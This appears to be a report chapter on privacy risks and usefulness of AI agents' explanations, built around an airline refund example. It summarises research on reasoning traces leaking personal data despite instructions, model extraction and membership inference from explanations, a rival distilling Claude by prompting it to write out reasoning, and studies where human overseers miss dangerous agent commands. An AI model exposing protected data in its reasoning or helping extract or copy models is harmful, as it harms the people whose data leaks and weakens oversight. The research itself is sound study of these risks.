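An explanation can be accurate and easy to produce and still reveal too much. The refund agent's log contains the passenger's medical note, although the decision required only her fare. Explanations can also reveal whose data a model learned from, help a competitor copy the model, or show a fraudster how to get past it. Letting fewer people read the explanation solves only some of these problems.

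### Personal data in traces

The booking lookup put the medical note into the log, and the agent may then have repeated it in its reasoning. The agent could also have added sensitive information that nobody gave it, for example by guessing at a disability from a question about wheelchairs, and a wrong guess would stay in the log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that reasoning entries may contain inferences about health or political opinions.

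*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) measured how often reasoning models write personal data in their reasoning traces despite instructions to use placeholders. Each prompt contained an invented person's profile with 26 facts, such as age and health conditions, a task such as booking a restaurant, and a question about whether the model should share one of the facts. Across 4,160 prompts, eight reasoning models wrote at least one real value in 19% to 78% of their traces, and six of the eight did so about half the time. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in 5% of its traces.

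About three quarters of the leaks that the researchers classified were simple recall. For example, when asked whether to share the person's age, the model began by writing the age down. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, privacy in the answers improved by about 10 percentage points. But the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points, which a check of the answers alone would have missed.

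Newer models have the same problem. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested models as simulated assistants for organisations such as hospitals and insurers. Each assistant's instructions contained the records of three people, one of them the logged-in user, and forbade it to tell that user anything about the other two. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

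This was a severe test, because the records were already in the prompt and nothing outside the model protected them. All the models were open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial models. The rates also varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B exposed protected data somewhere in 3% of its replies, and Apertus 8B in 87%. Even so, no airline should rely on instructing a model to keep medical notes out of its logs.

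Software can remove the data instead. Green and colleagues replaced personal data in the models' reasoning with placeholders before the models wrote their answers. On average, the models' privacy scores rose by 3 percentage points, and their scores for sharing the right facts fell by 8. An airline can avoid that loss by removing personal data only from the logged copy, after the agent has made its decision.

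### How long to keep a trace

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Logging rules often conflict with this by setting minimum retention periods. The EU AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems, the payment card industry requires a year, and US federal rules require a year in active storage followed by 18 months in cold storage. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, but their February version recommends keeping agent records for at least 12 months to satisfy the most common requirement.

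Whether the airline can refuse a passenger's request to erase her data depends on why it kept the data. The GDPR lets a company refuse if a legal obligation requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. A recommendation in a voluntary standard is not a legal obligation, and the AI Act's minimum retention period probably doesn't cover refunds. The airline would therefore need another reason, such as needing the data until the deadline for passengers to sue over a fare has passed. A standard should require operators to state a purpose and a maximum retention period for each kind of entry, as well as any minimum.

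Deleting the medical note early protects the passenger's privacy, but it also removes part of her evidence if she later alleges that the agent held her illness against her. The airline could instead delete the text and keep a record that the agent opened a medical note. That record would still be sensitive, but it would reveal much less, and an investigator could use it to compare refusal rates.

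### Explanations that reveal training data or the model

Attribution scores can reveal whether a person's record was in a model's training data, which matters when being in the data is itself sensitive, as with a model trained on one clinic's patients. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) explains that training tends to move a model's decision boundary, the line between one answer and another, away from the training examples. Near those examples, small changes to the input barely affect the output, so the attribution scores are small. Larger and more uneven scores suggest that a record was not in the training data.

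Their attack beat guessing on shopping records and hospital stays, which had hundreds or thousands of columns. It did no better than guessing on two datasets with far fewer columns, and it was ineffective on images. Memorisation probably accounts for much of the difference. The hospital-stay models were right on 98% of their training records but only 52% of new ones, while the models for one of the resistant datasets scored 85% on both. The researchers found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the model's error on each record.

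Explanations that cite influential training cases are riskier because they reveal training records directly. An attacker who requested many of them could recover nearly all of some datasets, and records from minorities were at particular risk.

Explanations can also give away the model. Take a credit score that adds up weighted inputs:

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn

A gradient explanation reports how much a model's score changes when each input changes slightly. For a linear model, those numbers are the weights w1 to wn, so a single explanation reveals how the model treats every input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to neural networks. The paper's attack copied a small image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries when using only the classifier's answers, according to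 *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations.

Counterfactual explanations leak information differently, by revealing points just across a model's decision boundary. An applicant told "You would have got the loan with €200 more income" learns what to change, but also learns one such point. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies of models on such pairs of refused and accepted cases. With 1,000 queries, a copy of an income-prediction model agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Offering several alternatives per person gives applicants more choice, but in these experiments it also made the models easier to copy.

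These attacks worked on older and simpler models than those behind agents. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026, and the targets they list are classifiers and similar predictive models, not language models. The results apply best to services that return numbers and answer many queries, such as a fraud-rating company that attaches attribution scores to every rating. By contrast, a notice telling the passenger that she would have received a refund with a flex fare reveals only the refund policy, which the airline already publishes.

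The closest evidence on language models comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and colleagues used probability information from OpenAI's public interface to recover the final layer of two small models for under $20. Suppliers therefore have a security reason to withhold these probabilities, which leave-one-out attribution needs.

An explanation can also expose the person it is about. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack, demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, that reconstructed customers' private inputs from their reported SHAP values. In another study, explanations revealed a sensitive attribute even after researchers had removed it from them, because other inputs were correlated with it. An airline that deleted the medical note but kept the attribution scores might still hold the medical information.

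There are defences against this leakage. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models. According to the review, its changes to the explanations cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on agents' explanations.

### Why developers hide reasoning

A language model's reasoning is probably worth more to a competitor than its attribution scores. Developers can train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. The models that Green and colleagues tested include Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on output from its much larger R1. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues turned an ordinary Qwen model into a capable reasoning model by training it on just 1,000 questions, each with reasoning written by a Google model.

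When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. It gave competitive advantage and user experience as reasons. It also wanted to monitor the full text, so it did not want to train the model to make that text look acceptable to users. OpenAI and Anthropic can now return the full reasoning in encrypted form. A customer's software can send it back at the next step but cannot read it.

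In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation. If it is accurate, hiding a model's reasoning offers limited protection, because a rival can ask the model to write out more reasoning.

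The airline stores the encrypted reasoning but cannot read it. If the passenger asks what personal data the airline holds about her, the airline cannot check whether the reasoning mentions her medical note. A standard that permits encrypted reasoning should therefore require suppliers to decrypt it when an operator, auditor or court has a legal right to the contents.

### When a reason helps someone evade the rule

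Suppose the fraud-rating agent flags anyone who asks for a third refund within 30 days. Disclosing this rule lets an honest passenger point out that two of her requests concerned the same cancelled trip, but it also lets a fraudster avoid the flag by waiting until day 31. *vCon Agent Session*, an IETF draft (McCarthy-Howe, 2026), lists fraud-detection logic among the things an agent's recorded reasoning may reveal.

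Some factors are more dangerous to disclose than others. The airline loses nothing by telling a passenger that her fare is basic, because she cannot change the ticket afterward. A bank that tells an applicant that his debts are too high may prompt him to pay them off, which makes him a better borrower. Secrecy is justified when people can easily change what a system measures without changing what it is supposed to detect, as with the 30-day limit. The law sometimes requires secrecy. EU rules against money laundering, for example, generally forbid a bank from telling a customer that it has reported him.

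Refusing to give a reason can also reveal confidential information. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who did not. Most people without a diagnosis got a plain "no", so a refusal was evidence of a diagnosis. An airline would make a similar mistake if it explained every ordinary denial and withheld its reasons only from passengers it suspected of fraud. It would do better to tell those passengers that an automated fraud rating contributed to the denial, name the company that produced the rating, and keep only the 30-day limit confidential.

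### Removing parts of a record

The best way to protect the medical note is to keep it from the agent. If the booking tool returned only the fare when the agent handled an ordinary refund request, the note could not enter the log or the reasoning, and nobody would have to ask whether it had influenced the decision.

Some personal data will get into the record anyway, for instance when a passenger mentions an illness in her message. McCarthy-Howe's draft covers traces stored in vCon, the format for recorded conversations. It lets an operator encrypt them so that only some recipients can read them, and delete individual reasoning entries. The operator must remove personal data and passwords from tool calls and results before sharing a record beyond its documented legal basis. The draft only recommends removing or encrypting reasoning that reveals sensitive methods. It is an individual draft,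 and its May version expired on 21 November 2026.

Redaction is harder than the draft suggests, partly because operators have to plan for it. The draft recommends storing a whole session as one block for archiving, but storing each tool call as its own block if the operator expects to redact. The airline may not know whether it will need to redact until a passenger complains. Signatures are a bigger problem, because the signature covers the whole vCon and removing an entry invalidates it. The airline could sign the shortened version, but the recipient would then have to trust that the airline had removed only personal data.

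Signing a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself would let the airline delete the entry's text without invalidating the signature. Sharif's draft already relies on hashes for privacy, but a hash protects only data that nobody can guess.

A birth date is easy to guess. A century contains about

100 × 365.25 = 36,525

possible dates. Anyone with the hash can compute the hash of every date and look for the match, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. If the hidden value is a fare type, there may be only two possibilities to try. Hashing the birth date together with one of the roughly 70,000 diagnosis codes used in the United States gives about 2.6 billion combinations, which a good graphics card can still try in about a second. Hashing a longer record doesn't help against someone who knows everything in it except the birth date.

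The remedy is to add a salt, which is a long random number, before hashing:

stored value = SHA-256(salt followed by "1984-03-07")

With a secret 128-bit salt, an attacker has to guess the salt as well as the date, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts. If the airline stores the salt beside the hash, anyone who gets the record can add it to each of the 36,525 possible dates. Each value also needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt for one value would make the others guessable.

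To prove the date to an auditor, the airline reveals the date and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. To erase the date, the airline deletes all copies of both. The hash stays in the chain, so the links after it can still be verified, but it no longer helps anyone find the date. Birkholz and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using cryptographic commitments that allow verification without keeping the content.

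After deletion, the airline also can no longer prove what the entry contained, which could benefit an airline under investigation. As a safeguard, the airline could send the passenger the recorded fare and its salt with the denial. She could then prove that the recorded fare was "flex" even if the airline had deleted its copy. SD-JWT, an IETF format, uses salted hashes in much the same way to let the holder of a signed document reveal some fields and hide others.

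### Showing the record to fewer people

Different people need different parts of the record, so a standard could set access by role:

| Reader | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Her recorded fare, the rule, the result and how to appeal | Fraud thresholds; data about her travel companions |
| Airline's engineer | Every step, including the agent's notes | Names and the text of medical notes, in most cases |
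| Auditor | The full record of disputed or sampled cases | Everyone else's records |
| Regulator or court | Anything in dispute, including trade secrets | Records unrelated to the case |

Restricting access settles most disputes over trade secrets. The EU Court of Justice's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet already allows a court to examine a scoring formula without publishing it. Auditors can likewise read a supplier's original reasoning traces without helping its rivals, but they would need strict rules against passing them on, because even a modest audit sample could contain 1,000 traces, the number used to train *s1*. Birkholz and colleagues add that operators have to record who read which records, when, and on what legal basis. This access log also contains personal data and needs its own protection.

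Two technologies could narrow access further by letting an auditor learn the result of a check without reading the data. One is trusted hardware, a processor with protected memory. The airline would load its full traces and an approved checking program, and the processor would release only the result and a signed statement of which program ran. For example, the auditor could learn how many denials relied on a fare that differed from the one in the booking, without seeing any bookings.

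Trusted hardware is vulnerable because the airline or its cloud provider usually has physical control of the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Trusted hardware is therefore better at keeping outsiders away from the data than at stopping a dishonest operator from faking a result.

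The other technology is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement about hidden data is true. The airline could store the fare from the booking and the fare from the agent's note as salted hashes, and the auditor could ask for a proof that the two fares match. If one hash were made from "flex" and the other from "basic", the airline could not produce that proof, which would expose the mistake. The proof would be worthless if the airline had made the first hash from a false fare, so the booking system should create that hash when it returns the result.

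Proving that two values were compared correctly takes little computation, but proving that a language model ran correctly takes much more. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had run correctly on one input, and most current agents use much larger models. Such a proof also shows only that a particular model produced the output, not why it wrote "basic".

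### Conflicts that restricted access leaves open

Even a record that only a judge may open is a store of personal data that can be stolen. Some attackers do not need the record. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker works out an explanation from the model's predictions, so they can succeed even after a company stops giving explanations. The conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data also remains. Experiments cannot resolve it because it requires a choice about which harm matters more. Legislators or data protection authorities could settle it by setting maximum retention periods for agent traces, with longer ones for cases in dispute.

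Restricting access would also make it harder for the passenger to contest a fraud flag, because she needs specific reasons to do so. An independent reviewer could see the 30-day rule and hear her side, but she would have to guess which facts to mention. Companies could test how much they gain from secrecy by giving flagged customers detailed reasons in some randomly chosen markets and general ones in others, then comparing confirmed fraud and successful appeals. If detailed reasons led to many more successful appeals and little more fraud, companies would have no good case for keeping such rules secret.

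A laboratory could also test claims about copying by training the same small model on a larger model's answers alone, on the answers with summaries of the reasoning, and on the answers with the full reasoning. If the summaries helped nearly as much as the full text, encrypting the reasoning would do little to prevent copying and would make auditors' work much harder.

For other leaks, Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation:

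added leakage = attack success with explanations − attack success without them

A comparison of leakage with and without explanations must give the attacker the same background knowledge and number of queries in both cases. Researchers could run this comparison on current agents, using the notices and stated reasons that a standard would require. If the explanations added almost no leakage, that would remove the privacy objection to them, but not to the logs behind them.

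## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even a cheap explanation that leaks no private information is wasted if its readers would make the same decisions without it. To be useful, it has to help them reject more of the agent's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct decisions. Experiments can show this only if they include both mistakes and correct decisions. People gave favourable ratings to the explanations that Vineis and colleagues produced from traces, but such ratings don't show whether anyone would have caught an error.

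### Early experiments with simple models

Much of the doubt about explanations comes from experiments on models that make single predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who could see the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. When the model badly misjudged an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were less likely to correct the mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

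*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions people make with a model's advice. Crowdworkers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The model was about as accurate as they were. Its advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

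Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only when the model was more accurate than either the person alone or the person and model together, so people would have done best by always agreeing with the model. Following an accurate model could also explain some newer results. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a language model's explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% on 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, but people can improve that much just by following a model that is usually right.

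### The user who approves an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Someone who read every request would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a more revealing experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission request partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check the default. The testers were also not risking their own code, so real users may be more careful.

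Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of them have probably just changed their minds, but the rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to one command among dozens. A standard that requires authorization checkpoints should therefore limit their number, because an airline supervisor who had to approve every booking lookup would soon stop reading the requests.

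People also miss errors when checking is their only task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

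The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run:

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time on wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, as the refund agent's probably would.

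For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the checklist to the trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary display, and people who caught an error did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, and that the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. When people missed an error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one.

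*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports a mistake more like the airline's. Some people who helped carry out an agent's plan did not notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task's requirements.

### The person affected

The passenger cannot inspect the agent's work and has to judge the decision from what the airline sends her. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in a similar position by giving high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with a model's answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five versions went to 25 people:

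| What people saw with each problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because the full trace produced an equally large difference. Each version also had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could explain much of the variation. People did accept wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, which is what matters most to someone deciding whether to appeal.

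A larger experiment is less favourable to traces. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 559 people answered ten LSAT-style questions with help from a model that got half of them right. Summaries of the model's reasoning increased trust but did not improve people's scores. People who saw the full trace before the answer scored lower than those who saw only the answer, although the traces came from a different model. All three groups greatly overestimated their scores.

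People do not always prefer the explanations that help them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six reasoning formats in a study of 50 participants. Participants preferred reasoning organised into plans or subproblems, but they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step text, and they wrongly flagged correct reasoning more often in the formats they preferred.

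### The illusion of explanation

Sarkar (2024) describes an "illusion of explanation", in which a model's text about its own output looks like an account of how it produced that output but isn't. Upol Ehsan and his co-organisers warn in the call for *MIRAGE*, a 2026 ACM IUI workshop, that explanations can inflate trust even when designers intend no harm. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) had argued that explanation should start from people's needs instead of from attempts to open the black box.

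Some evidence suggests that people overestimate what they learn from explanations. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions. According to the MIT Media Lab, deceptive explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation, though noticing invalid logic may help people resist them. Checking the logic would not help in the refund example, because the agent's logic is valid.

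Defenders of explanation reply that short explanations people can check, or ones that present both sides, work better than long, one-sided ones. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research that found explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones, according to a summary by Palod and colleagues.

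This reply is plausible, but the evidence for a one-line counterfactual is indirect, because none of these experiments gave people a short statement about something they already knew, such as which fare they had bought.

### What would reveal the wrong fare

The airline could send the passenger or a supervisor the full trace, a fluent summary or a one-line counterfactual. The summary might be "We carefully reviewed your booking against our refund policy, and your fare does not qualify." The counterfactual might be "We would have refunded a flex fare, but our system lists yours as basic." The experiments suggest these results, though nobody has tested them on this case:

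| Explanation | Would the passenger spot the error? | Would the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Possibly, if she reads as far as the fare | Possibly, by comparing the booking with the note |
| Fluent summary | Probably not, because it names no fare type | Probably not |
| One-line counterfactual | Probably, because she knows she bought a flex fare | Only after opening the booking |

The supervisor needs to see the two values side by side, such as "Agent's note: basic. Booking system: flex." But a program that can display the mismatch can also block the denial, so the airline should ask the supervisor to review only decisions that need judgment. For example, when the agent proposes to refuse an exception, the supervisor could read the best arguments for and against refusing.

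### The engineer and the auditor

Engineers are well placed to benefit from explanations because they often start with a known failure and can test a suspected cause. In *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that a tool that displays multi-agent system logs helped eight users locate failures more easily. Finding a fault nobody has reported is harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

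There is less direct evidence about auditors, but simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose an airline's agent gets 50 of 10,000 decisions wrong and an auditor reads 100 traces chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

If the auditor catches 13 in 24 mistakes, as participants did in the third browser study, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 24%. At just under four minutes per trace, the review would take about six hours. A program could compare the fares in all 10,000 records and give the auditor only the mismatches. Auditors therefore gain more from records that software can compare than from well-written explanations.

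### Testing explanations on their readers

A standard could require a test of whether intended readers catch errors:

1. Recruit people like those who will receive the explanation. For the refund notice, they would be ordinary travellers, each with a booking confirmation.
2. Give them a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions without revealing how many are wrong.
3. Give a comparison group the same decisions with no explanation.
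4. Record how often each group challenges wrong and right decisions, and how long people take.

Planting the errors means the tester knows the right answers in advance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also uses this approach. The cases need clear right answers because a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. When testing supervisors, wrong requests should be rare and come late in a realistic shift, since the Claude Code testers became less careful as their sessions went on.

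The score should be

share of wrong decisions challenged − share of right decisions challenged

so that a notice which merely makes everyone suspicious gains nothing. A pass mark could require a minimum score and an improvement over the comparison group.

Such a test need not be expensive. If 400 travellers each judge one wrong decision and 80% catch the error, the margin of uncertainty is about four percentage points. Palod and colleagues paid participants at most $5 for about 20 minutes, so 400 people would cost up to $2,000 at that rate, plus recruitment fees and staff time. Testing supervisors and auditors would cost more. An airline could test a fixed template once and reuse it, but if a language model writes each explanation afresh, the airline would need to test many samples.

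People who catch errors in a laboratory may not read a notice and act on it when they are passengers. To test whether the clause is worth its cost, an airline could randomly send passengers who were refused refunds either a plain denial with an appeal link or the same message with a one-line counterfactual. Staff who didn't know which message each passenger received would later review the denials. The airline would compare how many wrongly refused passengers got their money back, how many groundless appeals it received, and what those appeals cost to handle. It would then refund everyone it had wrongly refused.

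If the counterfactual raised the share of wrongly refused passengers who recovered their money from 20% to 30%, the airline would need about 300 wrongful denials in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 50 wrongful denials a day, the trial would take 12 days. The trial should run with automatic fare checks switched on. It would take longer because there would be fewer wrongful denials, but it would measure what the notice adds for the mistakes that the checks miss.
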